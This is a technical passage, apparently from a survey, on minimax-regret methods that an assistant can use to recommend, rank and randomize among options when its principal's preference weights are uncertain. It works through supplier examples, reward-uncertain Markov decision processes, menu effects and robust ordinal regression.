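Maximin also picks C on the full range of weights, but it still picks C after the observed choice, because C's lowest score is half a point higher than A's. It ignores A's three-point lead for a principal who cares only about cost. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that regret penalizes a choice under a given reward function only if some other choice would have done better under that function. Maximin takes less computation, and guaranteeing a minimum score is useful if a low one would do real harm.

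### Choosing by lottery

An assistant can sometimes lower its largest expected regret by choosing at random. Suppose $w$ can again be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the assistant picks C with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9. Cost and reliability then both average 49/9, or about 5.44, so the expected score is the same at every weight. The best proposal never scores more than 9, so the largest expected regret is $9 - 49/9$, or about 3.56, compared with 4 for C alone. No other lottery does better, because any that averages more on one objective averages less on the other.

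With two options, the best probabilities are easy to find. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the minimax-regret rule for deciding whether to treat someone when the data give only a range for the treatment's effect. The rule is to treat if the whole range is above zero, not to treat if it is all below zero, and to randomize if the range includes zero. The choice between A and C after the observed choice has the same form, since A's lead over C is somewhere between −0.5 and 3. If the assistant picks A with probability $p$, its expected regret is $0.5p$ in one worst case and $3(1-p)$ in the other. These are equal at $p = 6/7$, where both are about 0.43. An assistant that can't randomize adds the two ends of the range and picks A if the sum is positive. Here the sum is 2.5, so it picks A.

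Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, treat this as a game in which the opponent knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The best lottery can't do worse than the best single option, because picking that option with certainty is itself a lottery. If $W$ has $k$ corners, the option that is best at their average has a max regret at most $k$ times the best lottery's. This is because its regrets, added up over the corners, come to no more than those of any lottery, and a lottery's regrets add up to at most $k$ times its largest one. With two corners, a lottery can therefore at most halve the max regret. It would do so if A and B were the only proposals, since a coin toss between them cuts the max regret from 8 to 4. It also follows that when $W$ is an interval, guessing the midpoint and picking the best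 option there gives at most twice the smallest possible max regret.

The figure of 3.56 is an expected value, so whether the lottery is acceptable depends on whether the principal gets something close to the average. That happens if the principal places many similar orders, or can split one order between the two suppliers without changing the price or the service. A principal who buys once from one supplier gets either B or C. The draw gives B one time in nine, and a principal who cares only about cost then loses eight points. A one-time buyer might reasonably prefer to choose C, which guarantees a regret of at most 4.

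### Computing the rule for a list

For a finite list of options, the assistant can solve one linear program for each ordered pair. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. For option $x$ and rival $y$ it is

$$\max_w \sum_i w_i(y_i-x_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)\ge 0$$

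with one constraint of the last kind for every observed choice of $a$ over $b$. Five proposals take 20 programs and a thousand take 999,000. The assistant can skip any rival that is never best, since the opponent would never need it. In the table, the columns for D and E never supply the largest number in a row.

Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, use the same program for scalarizations other than a weighted sum. The program works whenever the overall score is linear in the weights, even if it isn't linear in the option's scores on each objective. For example, an ordered weighted average weights an option's worst score, second-worst score and so on, whichever objectives they come from. A Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of objectives, so two objectives can count for more together than separately. With ten objectives, that makes 1,024 weights, and the linear program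 becomes large. Allowing interactions only between pairs cuts the number of weights to 55.

Pairwise comparison breaks down when the options are combinations. A buyer who needs ten suppliers out of fifty has about ten billion possible selections. If the weights are known this is trivial, because the buyer takes the ten highest scorers. But Mastin and colleagues cite a proof by Averbakh that finding the selection with the smallest max regret is NP-hard even with only two possible sets of values. (NP-hard means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.)

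If the buyer can accept a lottery, the guarantee is better and much easier to compute. Mastin and colleagues replace each yes-or-no decision about an item with a probability of including it, which turns an integer program into a linear one. They prove that this finds the best lottery in polynomial time for any such problem that can be solved in polynomial time when the values are known, provided the unknown values come from a finite list or each has its own range. A lottery over at most $n+1$ selections of the $n$ items is enough to produce the required probabilities.

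Benabbou and colleagues instead generate a limited set of solutions, each the best or nearly the best for some sampled weights, and compute minimax regret within that set. This is fast, but it measures regret only against the solutions generated.

### Products with billions of configurations

Boutilier and colleagues compute exact minimax regret for products that a customer configures, such as a rental car with a choice of size, agency and safety features. They assume a product's score is the sum of values for small groups of attributes, such as a pool together with a fence. These values serve as the weights, and the assistant starts with a lower and an upper bound on each.

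Pairwise max regret is easy to calculate when each unknown value has its own bounds. If the chosen car and its rival have the same features in a group, the unknown value cancels. If they differ, the group adds the highest possible value of the rival's features minus the lowest possible value of the chosen car's. For instance, if the chosen car's seats are worth between 2 and 5 and the rival's between 4 and 8, that group adds $8-2=6$ to the regret. Pairwise max regret is the sum over all groups.

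Finding the best car is an integer program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The difficulty is that it needs a separate constraint for every possible rival. Constraint generation avoids writing most of them down:

1. Start a list with one arbitrary rival.
2. Find the option with the smallest max regret against the rivals on the list. Call that figure $m$.
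3. Find the rival, out of all of them, that gives this option its largest regret. Call that figure $r$.
4. If $r = m$, stop. Otherwise add the rival to the list and go back to step 2.

The true minimax regret lies between $m$ and $r$. It is at least $m$ because $m$ is calculated with the opponent limited to some of the rivals, and it is at most $r$ because $r$ is the max regret of an option the assistant could recommend. When $m$ and $r$ are equal, that option minimizes max regret.

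In the supplier example, with $w$ anywhere from 0 to 1, the procedure can finish with only two rivals listed. If the list starts with A, the best option against it is A itself, with $m=0$. A's worst rival is B, with $r=8$, so B joins the list. Against A and B, the best option is C, with $m=4$. C's worst rival is B again, with $r=4$, so the procedure stops without having listed C, D or E as a rival.

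Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on a car-rental problem with 61,917,360,000 configurations and 435 unknown values. It found the car with the smallest maximum regret in 40 seconds, after generating seven constraints. It also generated seven constraints for a real-estate problem with almost 48 million configurations, which it solved in two seconds. Both times are for ordinary PCs of the early 2000s. On random problems, the number of constraints stayed small, averaging 47 out of $2.8\times10^{16}$ for products with 30 attributes, but the running time still grew exponentially with the number of attributes.

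The assistant can also stop early, because $m$ and $r$ bound the answer at every stage. In one run on the car problem, the procedure generated its first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds and took 24.6 seconds to finish, with 57 constraints. The lower bound came close to its final value much sooner. After the principal answers a question, the assistant can start from the old list, which usually needs only a few additions.

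Observing a principal pick one car over another constrains many of the unknown values jointly, so the opponent can no longer set each group's values separately. The search for the worst rival then multiplies unknown values by yes-or-no variables for the rival's features. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product $U \cdot I$ with a new variable $Y$ that can't exceed $U$ and must be zero when $I$ is zero. This makes the program linear again but adds variables.

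### Policies

Policies are harder to compare than cars. In work they first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each. The assistant knows the probabilities of moving between states but has only linear constraints on the rewards.

Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is then $r\cdot f$. Visits have to balance, because the agent can only leave a state that it has started in or reached. These balance conditions are linear, so the set $F$ of possible visit counts is a polytope. It includes policies that act at random, which means that the rule already allows lotteries. With $\mathcal R$ for the rewards that fit the evidence,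 the problem is

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{g\in F}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(r\cdot g - r\cdot f\big).$$

The usual way to solve a decision process is dynamic programming, which works backwards one stage at a time. It fails here because it would let the opponent change the principal's priorities between stages. Suppose a principal buys twice, and the assistant picks A the first time and B the second. Together they score 10 at any weight, and the best pair scores at most 18, so max regret is 8. Treating each purchase separately would set $w=0$ for the first and $w=1$ for the second, and give a max regret of 16.

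Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation instead. Their master problem finds the best policy against a list of rival policies and rewards:

$$\min_{f\in F,\ \delta}\ \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\cdot g_i - r_i\cdot f \le \delta \ \text{ for every pair } (g_i,r_i) \text{ on the list.}$$

The master problem is a linear program that is easy to solve. The subproblem then finds the rival $g$ and reward $r$ that give the master problem's policy $f$ the largest regret. If that regret equals $\delta$, the procedure stops and $f$ is the minimax-regret policy. If it is larger, the procedure adds the new pair to the list.

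The subproblem is the hard part, because the opponent chooses $g$ and $r$ together and the return multiplies one by the other. The worst reward is still at a corner of $\mathcal R$, but with ten states, five actions and a separate range for each of the 50 rewards, there are about $10^{15}$ corners and almost ten million deterministic rival policies. Regan and Boutilier solve the subproblem as a mixed integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and found this practical only for small problems.

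For larger problems, a faster approximation drops the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. The resulting linear program misstates the value of the opponent's policy, but the reward it returns still fits the evidence. The method therefore finds the best policy for that reward and uses the resulting regret. On random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 90 states and 10 actions, each calculation took less than three seconds.

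The relaxed method can miss the worst-case reward, so the figure it reports is a lower bound on minimax regret. This is good enough for deciding what to ask the principal next, which was Regan and Boutilier's main purpose. But the policy's actual max regret could be higher, so an assistant that wants to guarantee the principal an upper bound on regret has to solve the exact subproblem at least once, for the policy it finally recommends.

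All of this assumes that the assistant knows how the environment responds to each action. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition of regret for a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. If only the rewards differ, the assistant can easily handle a finite list by finding the best return for each reward function and then solving the master problem once. If the transitions differ, one policy produces different visit counts in each process, and the linear program no longer applies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also finds that problems are much better behaved when all the candidate models share their transitions. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing regret under uncertain transitions is NP-hard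 even if each uncertain action leads deterministically to one of two states.

### Listing the policies that could be best

Finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are unknown, according to a proof by Xu and Mannor cited in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010). Regan and Boutilier also found a way to avoid the integer program. For any reward, the opponent's best reply is an optimal policy for that reward, so the opponent needs only supported policies, meaning those that are best for at least one reward in $\mathcal R$. (The paper calls these nondominated, in a narrower sense than Pareto-optimal.) If the assistant has a list of them, it can solve one small linear program per rival, as it would for a list of suppliers. On small random problems this took about a tenth of the time.

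Their πWitness algorithm builds the list starting with the best policy for an arbitrary reward. It tries changing one action in one state, and a linear program checks whether any reward in $\mathcal R$ would make the changed policy better than every policy on the list. If so, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward. They prove that some such change always exists while the list is incomplete, so the list is complete when no change works.

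The running time is polynomial in the number of supported policies, but that number can be very large. In problems with 64 states, Regan and Boutilier varied the dimension of the reward, which is roughly the number of separate values the assistant doesn't know.

| Reward dimension | Supported policies (average) | Time to find them (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
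| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered far less. With only two reward attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of supported policies from about 3 to 11. This is encouraging for a principal with a few objectives and a complicated environment.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to list the policies. Each supported policy is best in one flat-sided region of $\mathcal R$, and together the regions fill $\mathcal R$. The algorithm finds the walls of one region, crosses each into the neighboring region, and repeats until it has visited every region. Its running time is proportional to the number of supported policies, and in Oh and Kim's experiments it was often orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. Their random problems with 64 states and four reward dimensions had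 about 10,700 supported policies on average, a thousand times as many as Regan and Boutilier's, so the dimension alone does not reliably predict the number of supported policies.

An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. Suppose that for every reward in $\mathcal R$, the best policy on the list has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is then too low by at most $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, the recommended policy's true max regret is at most the computed figure plus $\varepsilon$, so the assistant can guarantee that bound. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with 256 states, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding those policies took less than two hours, and the assistant can do this before it meets the principal. Each regret calculation afterwards took less than half a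 second.

The πWitness algorithm doesn't report $\varepsilon$, so an assistant that stops it early can't tell how much to add. Regan and Boutilier address this in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. Within the region where one listed policy beats the rest of the list, the shortfall from the true optimum is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of that region. Their algorithm finds the corner with the largest shortfall, adds the best policy for that reward to the list, and repeats until the largest shortfall is small enough. In their tests, 500 policies cut $\varepsilon$ to under 1% of its initial value. As the principal reveals more and $\mathcal R$ shrinks, some listed policies are no longer best for any remaining reward. The assistant can replace these with new ones, which makes the figure more accurate without slowing down the calculation.

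## Ranking options by worst-case regret

A principal may want a ranked list instead of one recommendation, perhaps because the first-choice supplier could pull out. The obvious method is to sort the options by max regret, lowest first. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) describes the minimax regret rule as this kind of ordering. When the weight $w$ on low cost can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the five proposals rank C (4), E (5), D (6), then A and B tied (8). This ranking is strange because E comes second even though C beats it on both cost and reliability.

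### Why a dominated option can come second

E scores one point less than C at every weight, so its regret is always one point higher. C has the smallest max regret of the five proposals, so E ranks close behind it. A dominated option can't rank above the option that dominates it, but it can rank above all the others. A and B are each the best proposal for more than 40% of the weights, but their max regret depends only on the weights where their regret is highest.

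For the same reason, a higher place on the list doesn't mean the principal would probably prefer that option. D ranks above A, but A scores higher than D whenever $w$ is above 5/11, and those values make up more than half of the range.

One repair is to remove the dominated options before sorting. Manski notes that decision theorists agree on respecting dominance. Removing E doesn't change the other proposals' worst-case regret, because E is never the best proposal. The list becomes C, D, then A and B.

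This goes too far if the principal needs a backup. If C withdraws, no remaining option dominates E, and E has the smallest maximum regret. The assistant can instead choose the best option, delete it, recalculate regret among the rest, and repeat. This gives C, E, D, then A and B, the same order as the plain sort, but now the second-place option is the one the assistant would recommend if C were gone.

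The two procedures can produce different rankings. Suppose three other proposals score (10,6), (5,7) and (3,10), with the cost score first. Their max regrets are 4, 5 and 7, so a plain sort puts (5,7) second. But its regret of 5 is due entirely to the first proposal's low cost. Once the assistant deletes that proposal, the max regrets of (5,7) and (3,10) fall to 3 and 2, so (3,10) ranks second.

A principal who can take several options at once can't just pick from the top of either list. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe two identical projects. Going ahead with one costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while leaving it out costs nothing in A and 4 in B. If each project is judged separately, both should go ahead, because 3 is less than 4. But the worst-case regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither, and 4 for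 doing just one, so under minimax regret only one should go ahead.

### How an unchosen option changes the order

Suppose a sixth supplier offers Z, which scores 0 on cost and 13 on reliability, above the old ten-point scale's maximum. All weights are again possible.

| Proposal | Regret at $w=0$, without Z | Regret at $w=0$, with Z | Regret at $w=1$ | Max regret without Z | Max regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
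| A | 8 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Z | – | 0 | 9 | – | 9 |

Adding Z moves the recommendation from C to D. Z raises the best possible reliability by four points, which adds four points to every other proposal's regret at $w=0$. C's regret was already highest there, so its max regret doubles. D's regret was highest at $w=1$, where nothing has changed, so its max regret rises by only one point. The rule picks D from the six proposals even though D isn't the best under any weights. In a choice between D and one other proposal, the rule would pick A, B, C or Z over D, and D would tie with E.

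Adding a proposal that scores (15,0) instead would make A the recommendation, and adding one that scores (0,15) would make it B. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is uniquely best in some scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. They warn that this invites manipulation when a planner chooses between projects from several firms. For instance, D's supplier would gain by also submitting Z, even if it didn't expect Z to win.

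This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year when deciding which network reinforcement projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects whose costs are independent and add up. The rule selects only the second project when all three are available, but it selects both the first and second when the rejected third project is removed from the options.

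Comparing options two at a time can even send the assistant round in a circle. Take three suppliers scored on cost, reliability and speed:

$$x=(6,4,5), \qquad y=(4,5,6), \qquad z=(5,3,7).$$

If any weights are possible and only $x$ and $y$ are available, their maximum regrets are 1 and 2, so $x$ ranks above $y$. Pairwise comparisons also rank $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, which makes a cycle. When all three are available, each has a maximum regret of 2. Ranking the options within a single menu can't produce a cycle, because each option then has one fixed maximum regret. An assistant should therefore calculate regret against the whole menu rather than build the ranking from separate comparisons.

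### Whether regret should depend on the menu

The Z example violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an option isn't good enough to choose from a small menu, it shouldn't become good enough when the menu grows:

$$x \in M \subseteq M' \ \text{and}\ x \notin C(M) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \notin C(M'),$$

where $C(M)$ is what the rule chooses from the menu $M$. Here D isn't chosen from five proposals but is chosen from six. *Choice Structures in Games* describes a simpler violation. In *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player called Ida is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of those three disappears, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. No single preference order over the actions can reproduce both choices.

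In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that an undesirable option could influence the choice among the others, which he thought was a very serious problem. In practice, the regret ranking is also easy to manipulate, and adding or removing any option can change it. Hayashi (2008) shows that a decision maker who wants to stay fully consistent over time, both as information arrives and as opportunities change, can't let choices depend on the available opportunities in this way.

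Changing how the assistant combines regrets doesn't help much. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some probabilities. For unknown weights, this means averaging over a prior. With a mean weight of 1/2, an assistant that averages would switch from C to Z when Z is added. Independence allows this because Z is the new option and the other five keep their order.

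Manski's *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) defends minimax regret. A farmer deciding what to plant wants the best profit from the available crops, and that profit doesn't depend on what the farmer would have planted given a different list. In Manski's view, Chernoff reported an intuition without showing that the rule makes anyone worse off. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats violations of independence as a sign that the decision maker perceives ambiguity, not simply as errors.

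Z also matters because it is the best of the six proposals for every $w$ below 4/7. Before Z was added, a principal who cared only about reliability could lose at most four points by getting C. Now that principal loses eight, and an assistant that ignored this would be giving a false guarantee. By contrast, adding an option that is never strictly the best can't change the choice, unless the rule chooses the new option. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker condition in place of full independence. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition rules out the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior version of a product makes people more likely to buy the better version.

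Manski's argument is convincing for a single choice from a menu that nobody has manipulated, but it is weaker when suppliers can add proposals strategically or the menu keeps changing. In those cases the assistant can separate the options it compares against from the options it can choose. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, make this distinction for people who look back on opportunities they have given up. In their example, a student keeps planning to start studying tomorrow. She procrastinates if she measures regret only against the plans still open to her, but not if she also counts the plans she has given up. They prove that counting those plans prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. When information does arrive, counting them is still necessary but no longer enough.

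In the supplier example, this means fixing a benchmark menu in advance. If the assistant keeps the original five as its benchmark, adding Z changes nothing for the others. C stays first with a worst-case regret of 4, and Z comes last with 9. Nobody can then move C down the list by submitting extra proposals. But that 4 measures regret only against the original five, and a principal could still lose eight points by not getting Z.

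Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret against the median option's score instead of the best score. One extreme proposal hardly moves the median, and their result about adding one option to make another win doesn't hold for this version. In the example, C stays first with or without Z. But a supplier who could submit several proposals might still shift the median, and regret measured this way no longer bounds how much the principal could lose compared with the best option.

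### Shares, points and money

With Z on the menu, the order also depends on how the assistant measures a shortfall. Relative regret divides it by the best score available:

$$RR(x,w) = \frac{\max_{y\in X} S(y,w) - S(x,w)}{\max_{y\in X} S(y,w)}.$$

Relative regret divides each loss by the best possible score. At $w=0$, C scores 5 when 13 was possible, a relative regret of 8/13, or about 0.62. At $w=1$, D scores 3 when 9 was possible, a relative regret of 6/9, or about 0.67. These are their worst cases, so relative regret puts C back in first place.

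Relative regret only makes sense if a score of zero has a real meaning. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change absolute regret, but it cuts C's largest relative regret to 8/23 (0.35) and D's to 6/19 (0.32), so D comes first again. Relative regret therefore suits a measure like money saved, where zero means the principal saved nothing, but not a rating that could just as well have started at ten.

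Absolute regret depends on the units of each scale, but not on where each scale's zero is. Suppose the buyer scores cost out of thirty instead of ten for the original five proposals. With all weights still possible, C's max regret rises from 4 to 9, while A's stays at 8. The recommendation changes from C to A, even though the proposals are the same.

This happens because the overall scale of the weights affects every regret but can't be inferred from choices. Max regret compares one possible principal's loss with another's, so it needs a unit that means the same for both. Requiring the weights to sum to one sets this unit by assuming that one extra point on every objective is worth the same to every possible principal. An assistant could instead divide each regret by $w$ to measure loss in points of cost. If the assistant knows that $w$ is at least 1/5, the original five proposals then have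 the following max regrets.

| Proposal | Weights sum to one | Measured in points of cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 11 |
| D | 6 | 10 |
| E | 4 | 16 |

B goes from last to first, even though both columns describe the same possible principals with the same preferences. At $w=1/5$, a point of reliability is worth four points of cost, so a loss of reliability is large when the assistant measures it in points of cost. If each point of cost stands for a fixed amount of money and the principal wants to know how much money is at risk, the right-hand column shows this. If no objective has a natural unit, the choice of unit is a judgment about whose losses count for more, and the assistant should tell the principal which unit it used.

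Scaling every objective from 0 to 1, as *UCP-Networks* does, removes arbitrary units. A weight then measures how much the principal values moving from the worst level to the best on that objective, which is how *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) interprets weights. But someone still has to choose the ends of each scale. If the assistant takes them from the menu, Z widens both scales, and C and D tie with a max regret of 2/3. Fixing the ends in advance avoids this.

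The axioms used to justify these rules don't settle every such comparison. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that the standard axioms lead to maximin only if the possible payoffs in different states of the world overlap. If the payoffs in one state are always lower than in the others, a decision maker can ignore that state without breaking the axioms. The paper finds a similar dependence for minimax regret.

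### Rankings without a worst-case figure

The assistant can avoid the problem of units by asking only which of two options scores higher. Greco and colleagues call their approach robust ordinal regression. It starts with the principal's comparisons of some familiar options and keeps every value function that fits them, rather than picking one. An option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. For weighted sums, the pairwise max regret already contains the answer:

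$$x \succsim^N y \iff PMR(x,y,W)\le 0, \qquad x \succsim^P y \iff PMR(y,x,W)\ge 0.$$

Before the principal has chosen anything, necessary preference is the same as dominance, so the only necessary preference among the five proposals is for C over E. Each informative comparison adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, until the two relations are the same. After the observed choice of (7,3) over (3,7), which puts $w$ between 1/2 and 1, A and C are each necessarily preferred to B, D and E, and E is necessarily preferred to D. That settles seven of the ten pairs. Moving dominated options to the bottom of a list can be a mistake, because E is now at least as good as D at every remaining weight, even though only E is dominated.

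These preferences depend only on the sign of the difference between two options, so Z and the units don't affect them. The drawback is that the assistant can't rank some pairs, here A and C, B and D, and B and E.

The result also depends on which value functions the assistant allows. Greco and colleagues allow any sum of functions that never decrease in each objective, so a point of reliability can be worth more at one end of the scale than at the other. Under that assumption, the observed choice settles none of the other nine pairs. It shows that going from 3 to 7 on cost is worth at least as much as going from 3 to 7 on reliability, but it gives no information about the value of the reliability that A gives up below 3 or that B offers above 7. Six-sevenths of the ranking above therefore came from assuming a weighted sum, and without that assumption only the dominance of C over E remains.

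Where pairs stay unordered, the assistant can still report the highest and lowest rank each option could have. *Extreme ranking analysis in robust ordinal regression* (Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) finds these extremes over all the models that fit the principal's answers. A range of ranks is easier to read than a set of pairwise relations, but it doesn't show whether an extreme rank is typical. For example, after the observed choice, B could rank anywhere from second down to last, but it is second only at exactly $w=1/2$, where it ties with A.

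Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, adds this information. It puts a probability distribution $f$ on the weights and calculates how often each option takes each rank. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) defines the share for rank $r$ as

$$b^r(x) = \int_{\{w\,:\,\mathrm{rank}(x,w)=r\}} f(w)\,dw.$$

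With many objectives, analysts estimate these shares by sampling weights. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) combines them with necessary and possible preference and calculates each option's expected rank. If every weight is equally likely, the five proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Ranks, any $w$ | Comes first | Average rank | Ranks, $w \ge 1/2$ | Comes first | Average rank |
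|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 43% | 2.95 | 1–2 | 86% | 1.14 |
| B | 1–5 | 44% | 2.90 | 2–5 | 0% | 4.69 |
| C | 1–3 | 13% | 2.12 | 1–2 | 14% | 1.86 |
| D | 2–5 | 0% | 3.40 | 4–5 | 0% | 4.20 |
| E | 3–5 | 0% | 3.63 | 3–4 | 0% | 3.11 |

Before the observed choice, B comes first most often. C comes first only 13% of the time, but it is never far behind the best proposal, so it has the smallest max regret and the best average rank. After the choice, the order is A, C, E, D, B by both average rank and max regret.

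The method can also find the weights that would justify a given option. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes an option's central weight vector, which is the average of all the weights that put it first. If any $w$ is possible, the average weight on cost is about 0.79 for A, 0.51 for C and 0.22 for B. A principal who can't state a weight may recognize one of these as roughly right. If the scores are also uncertain, a confidence factor gives the probability that the option comes first at its central weights.

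The shares bring back some of the problems that necessary preference avoids. If Z were added, it would come first at 57% of the weights and A at 43%, leaving B and C with no share. Shares calculated for one pair at a time avoid this problem. For example, C beats D at 75% of the weights whether or not Z is included. Treating all weights as equally likely also isn't neutral, because the shares depend on how each objective is scored. If the buyer scores cost out of thirty and again treats all weights as equally likely, A's share among the original five options rises from 43% to 69%. An assistant that reports such shares is using a prior, and needs the same kind of evidence for it as an assistant that averages over the weights. Halpern and Leung's 2012 rule compromises between averaging and the plain worst case by multiplying each regret by a measure of plausibility before taking the maximum.

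## What protection against the worst case costs

Suppose the principal hasn't made any choices yet, so the weight $w$ on low cost can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Minimax regret picks proposal C. If $w$ is 0.8, C scores 5.8 and A scores 7.4, so the principal gets 22% less than the best proposal offers. An assistant that guessed 0.8 would have picked A. But if $w$ is actually 0, A scores 1 and B scores 9, so the principal gets eight points less than the best proposal offers, compared with four points less under C.

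The 1.6 points lost at $w=0.8$ are the cost of conservatism. This is the value that a principal with the true or typical weights loses because the assistant guarded against all the consistent weights. For the true weights $w^*$, it is the regret of the cautious option, $R(x^*,w^*)$. An assistant rarely learns $w^*$, so it may have to use a probability distribution $f$ that describes typical principals. If $\bar w$ is the average weight under $f$ and $x_f$ is the option that scores highest at $\bar w$, the cost is

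$$S(x_f,\bar w)-S(x^*,\bar w).$$

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that act in an unknown environment. They split the expected regret of any policy into two parts, and the same split works for options:

$$E_f[R(x,w)] = E_f[R(x_f,w)] + \big[S(x_f,\bar w)-S(x,\bar w)\big].$$

The expected regret of $x_f$ is unavoidable unless the assistant learns more about the principal. The part in square brackets is the extra expected regret from choosing something else. Suppose four principals in five care only about cost and the fifth cares only about reliability, so the average weight on cost is 0.8. A's expected regret is 1.6, because one principal in five loses eight points. C's expected regret is 3.2, half of which comes from choosing C instead of A. However, C reduces the largest possible regret from 8 to 4.

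Protecting against the worst case does not always lower the expected score. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average weight is 1/2, and C has the highest expected score as well as the smallest max regret.

### Why caution can be expensive

Max regret depends only on the corners of the consistent set, so weights that hardly anyone holds can decide the recommendation. Suppose the assistant knows that $w$ is at least $\ell$. For $\ell$ below 4/9, A's max regret is $8-16\ell$, while C's never falls below 3, so the rule switches from C to A once $\ell$ passes 5/16. A principal with $w=0.8$ loses nothing if the assistant can rule out people who give reliability more than 11/16 of the weight, but loses 1.6 points if it can't, however rare those people are.

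A wide consistent set also favours compromises such as C, which wins although it is rarely the best proposal. Principals with definite priorities are worse off as a result, because another proposal would suit them better.

Minimax regret is less prone to this than maximin. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) even calls regret rules optimistic, and notes that they can protect less against a bad outcome than optimizing for a best estimate. This happens in the supplier example once the observed choice has narrowed $w$ to between 1/2 and 1. Optimizing for a guess of $w = 0.55$ picks C, which scores at least 5.5, while minimax regret picks A, which may score only 5.

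The assistant can give up less for this protection by narrowing the set of possible weights, but then the guarantee may fail. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, explain that a set that is too small makes some actions look dominated when they aren't, while one that is too large makes some look worth considering when they aren't. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that $w$ is at least 0.6. A is then the best proposal at every remaining weight, so its max regret is zero. If $w$ is really 0.3, A scores 3.4 and B scores 6.6, so the principal loses 3.2 points despite a guarantee of losing none. The narrowest possible set is a single estimate treated as the truth, which Lazzati and Metelli found to be common in reward learning.

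### What experiments have measured

Vayanos and colleagues tested cautious elicitation on simulated principals whose true weights they knew. Their method picks questions that improve the worst case of the final recommendation. They compared it with random questions and four earlier methods, using 50 principals for each of several artificial datasets. The table shows the maximin version after ten questions, next to random questions and a Bayesian method by Sauré and Vielma. Guaranteed scores run from 0 (the guarantee before any questions) to 1 (the guarantee when the weights are known). A true rank of 1 means the principal got their favourite option.

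| After ten questions | Maximin method | Bayesian method | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed score, average principal | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Guaranteed score, worst-off principal | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| True rank, average principal | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| True rank, worst-off principal | 13.9 | 19.4 | 25.4 |

A method designed to raise guaranteed scores should do well on them, so the true ranks are more informative. Here the cautious method's true rank was about a third of a place worse for the average principal and more than five places better for the worst-off principal. After a single question, the Bayesian method was also slightly ahead on true rank for both the average and the worst-off principal. With two to nine questions, the cautious method was ahead for both.

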